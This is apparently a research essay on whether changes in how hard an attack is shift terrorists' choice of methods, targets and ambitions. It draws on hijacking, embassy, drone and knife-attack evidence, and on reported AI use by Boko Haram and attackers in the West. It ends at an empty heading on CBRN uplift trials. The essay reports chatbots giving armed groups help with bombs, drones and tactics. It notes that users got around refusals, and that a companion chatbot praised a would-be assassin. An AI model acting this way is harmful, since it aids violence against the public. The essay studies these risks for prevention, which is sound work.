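When an attack suddenly becomes easier or harder, this affects everyone who might attempt it, including people who never appear in captured files or court records. In January 1973, airports in the United States and other countries began screening passengers with metal detectors, which made hijacking a plane much harder. Economists treat the change as a natural experiment, an event they did not arrange but can study somewhat like a planned trial. If attackers choose partly by their chance of success, hijackings should have fallen and other attacks should have risen.

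### Metal detectors and hijackings

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested this with counts of transnational attacks, meaning those that involve more than one country, for each quarter from 1968 to 1988. They estimated how the numbers normally rose and fell, then checked whether they moved to a new level once the detectors arrived. In a simplified version with only hijackings and kidnappings, the equation for hijackings is

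H this quarter = a + b × (H last quarter) + k × (K last quarter) + d × D

H and K are the numbers of hijackings and kidnappings, and D is 0 before January 1973 and 1 from then on. Fitting the model to the data gives a, b, k and d. The detectors' immediate effect on hijackings is d, and a matching equation for kidnappings is used to test whether they rose as hijackings fell. If d is −3, b is 0.5 and kidnappings are ignored, hijackings fall by 3 in the first quarter. Because fewer hijackings in one quarter lead to fewer in the next, the fall eventually grows to 3 / (1 − 0.5), or 6 a quarter.

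Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats. Kidnappings, assassinations and sieges, in which attackers hold hostages in a building, increased. Bocchino's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* describes the result as a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other complex attacks such as kidnappings.

*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) combined this study with four others on airport security. The table gives the averages for airport security and the average for protecting embassies and diplomats. A period is three months in most of the studies.

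| Measure | Attacks counted | Average change per period | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport security | Hijackings | −6.3 | −8.8 to −3.1 |
| Airport security | Other attacks | +6.8 | +3.7 to +9.8 |
| Airport security | All results combined | −1.0 | −2.9 to +1.0 |
| Embassy and diplomat protection | All results combined | −0.5 | −2.2 to +1.3 |

The rise in other attacks roughly cancels the fall in hijackings, but these figures don't measure how many hijackers switched to kidnapping. The 6.8 is an average of separate results for bombings, assassinations, hostage-taking and attacks that caused deaths or injuries, and some events may be counted in more than one of these. Lum and colleagues offer the averages only as an illustration. They found just seven usable evaluations among more than 20,000 reports on terrorism. Enders and Sandler helped write three of the five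 airport evaluations, and four of the five relied mainly on the same chronology of attacks, so they are far from independent. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, rates airport screening as promising against hijackings, but warns that such old results may not apply to airports today.

Hijacking also became less attractive for other reasons at about the same time. Landes (1978), in *An economic study of US aircraft hijacking*, notes that the authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976, and that hijackers sentenced between 1972 and 1974 got almost 30 years on average. No hijacker died in an attempt before the third quarter of 1971, but 7 of the next 68 did. In the choice model, detectors lower the chance of success, and prison and death increase what a hijacker stands to lose, but the fall in hijackings doesn't show which effect mattered more.

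*Testing a rational choice model* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) examined hijackings before 1986 and estimated how security measures changed the risk of a new attempt. Metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new attempts less likely overall, but they reduced hijackings by non-terrorists and not those by terrorists. This casts doubt on the idea that attackers switched one-for-one from hijacking to kidnapping. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) explains that the count of transnational attacks includes hijackings by people who forced American flights to Cuba to seek asylum. These hijackers had no reason to kidnap diplomats instead, since that would not get them to Cuba. Some of the fall in hijackings may therefore have come from asylum seekers, and the rise in kidnappings from militants who would have turned to kidnapping anyway.

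*A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion Following the Introduction of Airport Metal Detectors* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) partly avoids this problem by studying only terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. It found that some other kinds of attack increased, but some decreased even though the detectors were not meant to prevent them. Criminologists call such a decrease a diffusion of benefits, and it suggests that a group that loses a favourite method may sometimes carry out fewer attacks overall.

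Hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, after hijackers found ways around the detectors. This is some evidence that people return to a method when it looks feasible again, although many of the hijackers at the start of the 1980s were also trying to reach Cuba. The airport studies are good evidence that difficulty affects the choice of method, but it is much less certain how many attackers switched.

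### Embassies, and whether attacks became deadlier

The United States fortified its embassies in October 1976 and again in October 1985. Enders and Sandler found fewer hostage sieges afterwards but, in the long run, more assassinations. The main change was in the target, as attackers increasingly avoided the guarded buildings and went after less guarded American diplomats elsewhere. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990), in *Assessing the impact of terrorist-thwarting policies*, found that security for American embassies also put other countries' diplomats at somewhat greater risk.

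The evidence for this switch is weaker than for the one at airports. Lum and colleagues found no significant overall effect of protecting embassies and diplomats, and no clear pattern in which attacks rose and which fell. In the airport results, hijackings fell and everything else rose.

These switches may have led to more deaths even if no attacker set out to kill more people. An assassination succeeds only if someone dies, whereas a siege can end with all the hostages alive. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings, although both could bring ransom, the release of prisoners and publicity. Sandler concluded, according to an article by the US National Science Foundation, that attacking people instead of facilities may have led to fewer incidents but greater human harm. Many attackers wanted the same things as before but had switched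 to a deadlier method, so a researcher who looked only at casualties might wrongly conclude that they had become more ambitious.

Attackers could instead have kept the same target and used more force. According to the University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017), Hsu and McDowall looked for this in attacks on aviation and American diplomatic targets from 1970 to 2001 and found that the attacks did not become deadlier. But they counted attacks with at least one casualty, so an attack that killed one person counted the same as one that killed a thousand. They could therefore have missed a few attackers who became far more ambitious.

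Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2020), however, found in *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* that the share of attacks that killed someone rose from 23 percent before October 2001 to about 64 percent afterwards. They interpret this as a backlash against efforts to prevent terrorism. But the United States also invaded Afghanistan and Iraq in those years, and excluding attacks in those two countries, the rise was only about 18 percentage points. Even that smaller rise could have come from anger, new groups or a change in methods, and we can't tell these causes apart from the share of fatal attacks alone.

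*Target Hardening and Terrorist Signaling* argues that some attackers want to show strength or determination, so defences can make a target more valuable to them even if the attack fails. Such attackers might not switch at all. The paper's example is al-Qaeda, whose view of aircraft and airports changed as security tightened after 2001. In the choice model, v(h) rises as p falls, which may keep the score high. By the same reasoning, if a difficult attack appeals partly because few people could manage it, an AI assistant that made it look easy would reduce its prestige.

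### Bomb manuals and practical skill

Bomb-making instructions became much easier to get as they spread online from the 1990s, but explosives and experience did not. If a lack of instructions had been holding many people back, bombings should have increased.

Transnational attacks fell as the web reached the public. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) gives State Department counts of 665 attacks in 1987, 440 in 1995 and 274 in 1998. Bombings made up over half of transnational attacks between 1968 and 2021. If that was also true in 1987, bombings alone that year outnumbered all attacks in 1998.

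But the Cold War had also ended. Bocchino reports that Enders and Sandler attributed a decline in attacks on American targets partly to weaker state sponsorship and less interest in Marxism. Those changes could have hidden an increase in attacks caused by the manuals.

Attacks within single countries then increased. From 2005 to 2020 there were more than 12 for every transnational attack, up from just over 3 between 1970 and 2000. War is a more likely cause than the internet. *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2019) looked at 52 religious extremist groups that appeared between 2001 and 2006, 23 of them in Iraq after the invasion. Members of the groups in Iraq could learn from experienced fighters and find weapons nearby, so a rise in bombings there is weak evidence of what someone working alone from a manual would do.

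Attacks became more harmful in the 1990s. Enders told Bocchino that terrorists had moved from small bombs and incendiary devices to larger, deadlier bombs. Sandler reports that a transnational attack after the Cold War was 17 percentage points more likely to kill or injure someone. He connects the increase to religious motives, because groups that declare a holy war may treat a whole people as the enemy and have less need to win outside support. If he is right, attackers wanted more casualties for reasons unrelated to feasibility, and used larger bombs to cause them. Better instructions may have helped them do so.

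Kenney's *Beyond the Internet* (2010) gives a reason to expect manuals to have a limited effect, because it disputes the common belief that terrorists can use the internet to prepare attacks without training camps or practical experience. Kenney distinguishes technical knowledge (techne) from practical knowledge (mētis), much like the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Broekaert and Clarke add that he considers practical knowledge far more valuable, and that its value leads groups to learn by doing.

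Breivik's trouble with his car bombs fits this view. Online instructions can still be enough for a smaller attack. The brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013, killing three people, had copies of al-Qaeda's English-language magazine, which had published bomb-making instructions. Two of the four men who bombed London in 2005 had trained in Pakistan, and that attack killed 52 people besides the bombers. The two attacks differed in many other ways, so the difference in deaths is only weak evidence of how much training adds.

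The manuals probably drew some individuals towards bombs, but any effect was too small, or too hard to separate from the effects of wars and politics, to see in the totals. There is little sign that they changed targets or casualty aims. A chatbot could have a larger effect than a manual because it can answer questions when something goes wrong. But the user would still have to notice the problem and describe it correctly, which takes some of the practical knowledge he lacks.

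### Who adopted consumer drones

When consumer drones went on sale, violent groups gained access to equipment as well as information. Broekaert and Clarke describe four phases in how such groups adopt this kind of technology. In the first, early experiments often fail. In the second, groups improve their tactics while companies improve the product. Effective use rises sharply in the third phase. In the fourth, governments develop countermeasures and the groups try to adapt.

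The Islamic State went through these phases unusually quickly. It dropped explosives from drones and used them to observe the battlefield during artillery and vehicle-bomb attacks. It built the programme without a state sponsor and made drones an important part of its propaganda. Drones were a new weapon for the group, but it used them mostly against soldiers and fighters it was already attacking. Small drones carry little, so the group was not usually trying to kill more people in one attack by using them.

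Armed groups in Colombia took longer to adopt drones on a large scale. Their wave of attacks in 2024 and 2025 came about eight years after the Islamic State used drones in the battle for Mosul. Consumer drones were on sale throughout that time, so access alone was not enough to bring about widespread use. Drones also improved over those years, and the war in Ukraine showed what cheap ones could do. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the limits of earlier drones and how much from the lack of a proven example.

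A drone can also reach people whom a gunman can't, but in two cases attackers who used drones changed only their weapon or means of delivery and kept much the same targets. In November 2021, attackers used explosive drones against the Baghdad home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, who survived. Militants had already fired rockets into the same guarded district many times. In 2023, Lashkar-e-Taiba, which had long sent fighters into India, used a drone to carry a man into Punjab.

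### The turn to knives and vehicles

In September 2014, the Islamic State's spokesman, Abu Muhammad al-Adnani, urged supporters abroad to kill with whatever they had, including knives and cars. Truck attacks followed in Nice, Stockholm and elsewhere. An organisation these people admired had now endorsed simple attacks, while knives and vehicles had become no easier to obtain or use.

Attackers used simpler weapons and often struck open streets, but they still wanted to kill. In July 2016 a man drove a truck through a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, more than the four bombers killed in London. That death toll was exceptional, and someone with a knife can rarely expect to kill more than a few people. The Islamic State encouraged these simpler attacks, accepting fewer deaths in most of them in exchange for more people willing to attack.

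It is difficult to say how many attacks the call caused. During the same years, the Islamic State declared a caliphate and then lost most of its territory. Travelling to join it became harder, so some people who would once have gone to Syria may have attacked at home instead. Police were looking for bomb plots, which made a knife or vehicle attack safer to prepare, much as metal detectors had made other attacks more attractive than hijacking. News of each vehicle attack could also give the next attacker the idea.

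This turn suggests that a person's plans can change when someone points out an option and approves of it. Technical help can't explain the change, since nobody needs much help to use a knife. A chatbot can point out options, but it doesn't have a movement's authority or an audience that will celebrate the attacker, and those may have mattered more than the idea itself.

### What carries over to AI

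The best measurements come from methods that became harder, and making a method easier may not have the opposite effect. A hijacker who can't get past a metal detector has to find another method, accept a higher risk or give up. But someone who already has a gun can keep his plan when a chatbot makes it easier to attack with a different weapon, and the slow spread of drones suggests that many groups would do the same.

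AI also makes many activities easier at once. If it made every attack easier by the same proportion, attackers would have less reason to switch methods, because no method would become easier relative to another. But a difficult attack could still become feasible. Suppose a lone attacker has 50 days before he expects to lose his nerve or attract police attention. A simple attack takes him 10 days to prepare and a difficult one takes 60. If AI halves both times, the difficult attack still takes six times as long, but he can now prepare it in 30 days. Whether he chooses it depends on how much more he values the result.

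This makes AI assistance more like extra money or members than like the removal of a metal detector. In Bocchino's article, Enders argues that guarding one kind of target encourages attackers to switch to another, while taking away their money, weapons and people reduces every kind of attack. By the same logic, an assistant that adds to attackers' resources could increase every kind of attack without much changing the proportions.

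Glazzard and colleagues argue in their Combating Terrorism Center article that AI helps more with research on targets than with new methods. If they are right, AI should change attackers' choice of target before it changes their choice of weapon. The embassy studies support this, because attackers found less protected victims without needing a more advanced weapon. With AI, however, attackers could move towards better-protected victims if easier research reveals when those victims are exposed. None of these natural experiments shows that making a method easier leads people to want more deaths, but none involved a sudden, large improvement in ordinary people's ability to cause mass casualties.

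AI's effect will be harder to measure than that of the detectors, which everyone could see and which arrived at a known date. AI systems improve every few months, people use them in private, and two attackers with the same chatbot may have very different ideas of what it can do. CBRN events are also rare, with START recording an average of at most two or three a quarter since 2017. Even if the events were independent and the true rate stayed at 2.5 a quarter, the count would be at least double or at most half that rate in about 40 percent of quarters by chance alone. An analysis like Enders and Sandler's could therefore need years of data to detect even a large change in how often attackers choose these weapons.

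## Attackers known to have used AI

People who plan attacks use AI in private, so asking them is one of the few ways to find out what it has changed for them. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, asked former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria. She published the results on 10 July 2026 as *God has helped us, and so will AI*, which comes from a remark by a former commander.

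Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both of the movement's factions, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and its rival, JAS. They included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich says that she had worked on the case for almost a decade and still had to build a lot of trust before people would talk.

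*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. Most of the AI use they covered took place in 2024, according to *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* (ASIS International), though *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that some took place as late as mid-2025. If ADF Magazine is right that the interviewees were last involved in 2024, they had only second-hand knowledge of anything later. The study therefore shows what a committed group did with chatbots much weaker than today's.

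The accounts also depend on the interviewees' memory and honesty. A former commander may exaggerate how advanced his old group was, or credit AI with an idea that one of his men had. France 24 reports that Graig Klein, who has studied jihadist groups' use of AI at Leiden University, said the interviews supported what his research had begun to uncover. That makes it unlikely that the accounts were entirely invented, but it doesn't show whether a particular idea came from a chatbot.

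### Trainers and AI units

Islamic State operatives began training members of ISWAP, a Boko Haram faction, to use chatbots around 2023. They taught in person and online, and one session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across ISWAP's territory. Chow describes a workshop where a former commander first saw the logo of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The foreign trainers also supplied laptops, encryption software, paid subscriptions and help afterwards. JAS, another Boko Haram faction, received training through different jihadist contacts.

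Both factions then set up AI units of five to 20 people behind the front line, which used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Ordinary fighters generally could not use these systems themselves, so they sent questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who asked a chatbot and passed back the answers. When a system refused to answer, trained users often found a way around it.

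In Boko Haram, a chatbot could change the leaders' aims but had little chance of changing anyone else's, because a fighter with an unusual idea needed a commander's approval, and the commanders were already running a war. A lone attacker can ask a chatbot anything and pursue whatever ideas come up without needing approval.

Juelich said in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) that Boko Haram had adopted AI faster, more extensively and more systematically than she had expected. Broekaert and Clarke had criticised terrorism research for sometimes portraying extremists as swift and skilled adopters of new technology. Boko Haram was fairly swift, though it had outside help. Juelich argues in her report that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organisation spreads technical skills across its provinces.

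### How Boko Haram's attacks changed

The group's weapons stayed conventional. Former members said AI had helped them make more powerful bombs, identify captured military hardware, and repair and maintain weapons. Some said it had helped them build better armed drones, and ASIS International reports that the group also used it to make bombs that caused fewer casualties in its own ranks. The interviews don't show whether the group made more powerful bombs because it had decided to kill more people in each attack, or because it had always wanted to and was now able to. Making bombs safer for its own members would not require a change in aims.

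The clearest account involving a target comes from Aleke's *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*, which relays a *New York Times* report. A defensive trench frustrated the group's assault on a military base. Members had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film, and after the assault they asked a chatbot how to do the same over a trench. The group had therefore chosen the target before it turned to AI, and the idea of jumping came from the film.

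AI may still have affected the choice of target by preventing a change. Metal detectors pushed some hijackers towards other kinds of attack, and a trench might have pushed ISWAP towards an undefended village. A chatbot that offered a way across gave the group a reason to keep attacking the base. Anyone looking for changes of target would miss this effect.

Eighteen fighters died training for the plan and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. One former member told Juelich, "Trial-and-error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." The motorcycle training must have involved plenty of trial and error, so the group seems to have trusted AI far more than the help it got justified.

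The change in tactics was larger. A former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60 of them, and had learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. The group might have learned this from its losses without a chatbot. But if the smaller attacks worked, the same 200 men could have carried out ten of them. The group could then have done more harm without changing its weapons or the kinds of targets it chose, or aiming for more deaths per attack.

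Juelich did not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, and she does not claim that it made possible any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out. ASIS International quotes her report as saying that complex operations, such as coordinated drone attacks at several sites, would be impossible with any single improvement alone. That passage compares several improvements with one, not the group with AI to the same group without it. In the interviews, the former members mostly describe asking for advice and then deciding for themselves. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) goes beyond these accounts in suggesting that AI is automating terrorist groups' planning and decision-making.

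### Openness to mass-casualty weapons

Some of the former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, which is the study's most direct evidence about ambition. The Decoder quotes Juelich as saying that, according to some of them, the group had "previously considered" such weapons. Neither faction has acquired chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The published accounts don't give the date when the group considered these weapons, which matters a good deal. If it was before 2023, the idea came first and AI could at most have revived it. If members began talking about such weapons after seeing what chatbots could do with explosives, that would be at least the start of a shift in ambition. Being open to a weapon also doesn't mean much by itself, since people can easily tell an interviewer that they would have used it.

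The group's actions are more informative. It had money, foreign allies, trained operators and accounts with several AI companies, and it used them for bombs, drones, motorcycles and troop numbers. Earlier studies found that groups with many members and alliances are the most likely to pursue CBRN weapons, so this group is a reasonable test. For the period the interviews cover, the result favours the view that AI improves the attacks a group already carries out. It fits both the preference and the constraint explanations, because the group may not have wanted CBRN weapons, or the chatbots of 2024 may not have been good enough to make the attempt look worthwhile.

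Juelich told the Washington Examiner that the emphasis on chemical and biological scenarios overlooks how extremist groups are actually adopting AI. She wants governments and companies to concentrate on the "operational middle ground", meaning the ordinary problems that AI helps a group solve. But she also treats the former members' openness to worse weapons as a warning. These positions are compatible, because a group that routinely uses chatbots to solve its problems would presumably also use them to pursue worse weapons if it decided to.

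There are signs of similar use elsewhere, though the evidence is thinner. DW reports that researchers believe JNIM, the al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, has used AI to help modify its drones. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) covers a report by MEMRI, which monitors jihadist media and gathered three years of examples from the Islamic State, al-Qaeda, Hezbollah, Hamas and others. The article also quotes a prediction that AI's biggest benefit to jihadist groups may be exposing unknown weaknesses in security systems and infrastructure. If so, AI would affect the choice of targets more than weapons. Boko Haram's record so far is closer to the gradual improvement that CSIS expects.

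### Plots in Europe and North America

Most attackers in Western countries have no trainers, units or commanders. In July 2025, the United Kingdom's reviewer of terrorism laws still described their use of generative AI mostly as a future risk (Hall, 2025). In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, he predicted that terrorists would exploit it and sorted the possible harms into seven categories. By 28 October 2026, ICCT had identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, about one every two months.

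ICCT looked at operational uses of AI, such as preparing an attack, and not at propaganda. It analyzed twelve violent plots in which attackers had support from chatbots. It gives a minimum of eleven for the two regions, so the twelfth may come from another place or an earlier year. Twelve is a small number compared with the almost 3,000 crimes of terrorism or targeted violence that START counted in the United States alone over three years. The true number of AI-assisted plots is probably higher, since investigators learn about a chatbot only if they search the right device or the attacker mentions it.

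The number of attackers known to have used AI also seems to be rising. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, found a significant increase that year in plots in which attackers used commercial AI tools. According to Small Wars Journal, the attackers used the tools to learn, research and plan faster, to visualise scenarios and to get step-by-step guidance. Even if a chatbot supplied no new facts, it could make an attack seem more feasible by helping the attacker visualise it and turn a vague wish into a numbered plan.

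But chatbots have become common everywhere, and attackers would use them more often for that reason alone. Counts of AI-assisted plots can also mislead because people who plan complicated attacks have more questions to ask, and so more reason to consult a chatbot. Suppose that 80 people are planning simple attacks and 20 are planning complex ones. Suppose also that a tenth of the first group and half of the second consult a chatbot, and that nobody changes plans as a result.

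| | Consulted a chatbot | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple plots | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Complex plots | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Share that are complex | 56% | 12% | 20% |

In this example, complex attacks are more than four times as common among the chatbot users, although AI had no effect. A researcher who compared the two groups might conclude that AI had made people more ambitious. A better measure would be the share of complex attacks among all plots before and after chatbots became common, which stays at 20 percent here. With only a dozen known cases, however, even a real change in that share would be hard to detect, and other causes, such as wars or new police methods, could have produced it.

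Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that terrorists mainly use AI for "operational assistance", including surveillance, target selection and basic guidance on bombs. Surveillance usually comes after an attacker has a target in mind. Without knowing exactly what the attackers asked for, it is hard to tell whether "target selection" means that a chatbot helped someone decide whom to attack or that he asked for the opening hours of a building he had already chosen.

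### Five attackers and what they asked

Court documents and police statements give more detail about a few individuals. As with the groups that sought CBRN weapons, the order of events matters most.

| Case | Weapon and target | Reported use of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor, December 2021 | Crossbow; the Queen | Talked over the plan with a companion chatbot | Police arrested him; nobody hurt |
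| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Explosion in a vehicle; Trump hotel | Questions about explosives, ammunition and fireworks | Attacker dead, seven people hurt |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Car bomb; fertility clinic | Research on explosives | Attacker dead, four people hurt |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Knife; school | Help with preparations | Three pupils hurt |
| Delhi, November 2025 | Explosion in a car; near the Red Fort | Research on bombs, reportedly including a rocket | More than a dozen dead |

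The order of events is clearest in the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle. Prosecutors said that he had applied for posts with the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards to get close to the royal family. He created his chatbot "girlfriend" only in December 2021, a few weeks before he went to the castle, and exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it. When he said that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. He evidently had the target in mind before he created the chatbot, so it had no part in his original choice, though it may have strengthened his resolve.

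The Las Vegas attacker, Matthew Livelsberger, was a US Army special forces soldier who shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump International Hotel. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT questions in the days before the attack. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activity. If so, it added little to his ability to carry out the attack, though it may still have made him more confident that the device would work. Police also said he had considered an attack at the glass skywalk over the Grand Canyon. He may therefore have changed his target, but the questions police described were about materials and don't link that change to ChatGPT.

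Guy Edward Bartkus blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, and prosecutors charged Daniel Park with supplying material for the bomb. According to the federal complaint, Bartkus used an AI chat application to research explosives about four months before the attack, three days before Park came to stay with him. The complaint also alleged that Park had been buying one of the ingredients since October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This suggests that Park's interest in explosives began without a chatbot, though it doesn't show when Bartkus decided to use a bomb. Bartkus's belief that people should not be brought into the world without their consent is enough to explain his choice of target. Park died in custody in June 2025, so the allegations were never tested at trial.

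Three days after the Palm Springs bombing, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala. He reportedly wrote in a manifesto that he had used ChatGPT in his preparations. It isn't clear whether he had chosen the knife or the school before he began using it, but he made no visible move to a more difficult weapon. A chatbot can lower an attacker's ambitions as well as raise them, and he may have considered such a weapon and dropped it, perhaps because ChatGPT refused to help or made it sound difficult.

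It is unclear whether AI changed the attackers' ambitions in the Delhi case, though at first it looks like the best candidate for such a shift. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports a finding by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. The charge sheet reportedly says that the main accused asked about a rocket, but the device that killed people was in a car. Police had just arrested several suspected members of the cell and seized nearly three tonnes of explosive material, so the driver may have acted in a hurry or set off the explosion by accident. The rocket might have been a later plan, an abandoned one or only a question, and it is still unclear when the idea arose.

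None of the five cases shows an attacker escalating beyond their existing intentions after using AI. In two cases, Windsor and Palm Springs, there is some evidence that the attackers or their helpers were moving towards the attack before they used AI. In the other three, it is unclear which came first. All five attackers used weapons or methods that were familiar long before chatbots, although one tried to kill a head of state.

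### When AI itself is the grievance

AI can also influence attackers' choice of targets without helping them carry out an attack. ICCT points to research on how AI might create grievances, for instance through job losses or social isolation, and might make targets of data centres and the heads of AI companies. Someone who loses his job to an AI system and throws a petrol bomb at a data centre has chosen a target he would not have chosen ten years ago, even if he has never used a chatbot.

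In the choice model, his grievance raises v(h), while uplift raises p or lowers c. An AI company could therefore block every request for help with violence and still do nothing about his grievance. A count of "AI-related attacks" that included him would also exaggerate how often AI makes attackers more capable.

One person can be affected in both ways. If the same man asks a chatbot when the head of the company leaves for work, and switches his target from the data centre to the executive because the answer makes that look easy, his anger explains why he is attacking the company, and the chatbot's help explains the change of target. It helps to ask whether he would have made the same choice if he had been just as angry but had no AI to consult.

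Chatbots may also shape grievances through conversation. ICCT cites research arguing that their design tends to reinforce radicalisation. Chail's chatbot "girlfriend" flattered him, and no one has reported that it gave him technical help. A chatbot could change someone's aims by persuading him that more people deserve to die, even if it didn't change what he thought he could do. Such persuasion could matter more than technical help, and a test that measures only whether a model gives useful instructions would miss it.

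### What chat logs could show

A complete, timestamped record of an attacker's conversations could settle some of these questions. Suppose a man first asks about knives. A week later he asks, in general terms, how to hurt more people, and the chatbot mentions an attack he has never brought up. He asks whether someone like him could manage it, gets an encouraging answer, and starts buying materials for it the next day. This sequence would be good evidence that his ambitions had shifted. If his first message instead named the weapon and asked how to fix a fault in it, the chatbot could not have given him the idea.

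AI could still have kept him from giving up on the weapon. Someone who already wants a harder weapon may be about to abandon it when a chatbot solves the problem that was stopping him. The same weapon would then appear throughout the log, even though he kept to it only because of AI's help. An investigator would have to look for signs of doubt, such as questions about alternatives that stop once the attacker gets a useful answer.

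A chatbot log also begins only when the attacker starts using the chatbot. He may have had the idea years earlier from a film, a friend or a propaganda magazine, so investigators need his earlier searches, purchases, diary and messages as well. In the Palm Springs case, the most informative date in the complaint is that of a purchase rather than a question to an AI system. Chail's job applications were similarly informative in the Windsor case.

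Chat logs can be misleading because users may lie about their aims. Former Boko Haram members, for example, said they disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects. Curious people, novelists and frightened citizens also ask about highly destructive weapons. A question about a rocket or a nuclear bomb is therefore weak evidence that someone intends to build one, unless they also spend time or money on it.

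One account may also carry questions from several people. DW reports that Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, researchers at the company Moonshot who follow extremist channels on Telegram, saw users share prompts and links to conversations and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. In Boko Haram, the operator typed a question that may have come from a fighter several ranks below. A log that seems to show one person moving from small plans to large ones could therefore show two people with different plans. A user who switches AI companies or opens a new account also leaves only part of his history in each place.

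The public rarely sees even those pieces. Police and prosecutors release the questions that help prove a crime or explain it to the press, and one shocking question does both better than many dull ones. A court needs to know whether the accused planned an attack, but it seldom needs to know whether he would have planned a smaller one without AI. If the attacker dies, as in Las Vegas and Palm Springs, there may be no trial and no chance to ask him. Investigators could publish the dates and subjects of the messages without any instructions they contain, which would often be enough to establish the order of events.

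AI companies hold much better evidence than outsiders. OpenAI says it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement when it finds misuse. Hersman wants a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine such information with classified intelligence, because each group now holds only part of the evidence. If companies could identify accounts that Boko Haram's units used, they could check whether the units' questions grew more ambitious between 2023 and 2025 or stayed with bombs and motorcycles.

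AI companies could also learn from refusals. The same request sometimes gets an answer and sometimes doesn't, partly by chance, so a company could compare what users with violent aims asked for next. If those who received help moved on to harder weapons or larger targets more often than those who were refused, this would be better evidence that AI help changed their choices than any single case. The comparison would still be incomplete, because a refused user may take the question to another company, and a ban ends the company's record of a user when it would be most useful.

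## Tests of chatbots and trials with novices

In a controlled test, researchers set the user's goal, and they know which AI system he had and how people did without it. Everyone in a trial gets the same task so that researchers can compare their scores, and a participant who switched to something more ambitious would score badly. Such a trial estimates how much AI raises the actual chance of success with one attack. It doesn't measure whether AI changes an attacker's ambitions, because that depends on how he compares several attacks.

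### Goals set by the tester

The clearest case is a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights of a pre-release AI model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how 527 novices wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The study divides an attack into steps, and the first three are choosing the type of weapon, the agent and the target. The researchers made those three choices and asked the participants to plan the rest.

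They also specified the attacker. In three of the four scenarios he was an "incel", from an online subculture of self-described involuntary celibates, who had $7,500 and wanted at least 100 casualties. A one-page profile gave his life history and motives. The researchers judged that this ideology did not fit the pursuit of nuclear weapons, so for the nuclear scenario they changed him to a smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and $75,000. They evidently recognised that an attacker's aims and choice of weapon are linked.

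One group planned with a search engine, another used the AI model from the start, and a third planned without the model, then used it to revise their plans the next day. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI. Amazon counted the help as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon says the model no longer exceeded the company's thresholds after further training and better filters.

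These ratings don't measure what the participants thought they could achieve. Even the experts disagreed about the plans' chances, with scientists giving the AI-assisted biological plans an average 2.6 percent chance of causing mass casualties and specialists in terrorism and crime giving the same plans about 20 percent. A novice's estimate could be lower or higher than both.

Except in the nuclear scenario, the study excluded people with no technical training, on the grounds that they could not act on the model's guidance. This makes sense for measuring danger, but it means the trial can't show how such people respond to AI, and they may be especially prone to false affordances.

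### When the system proposes the target

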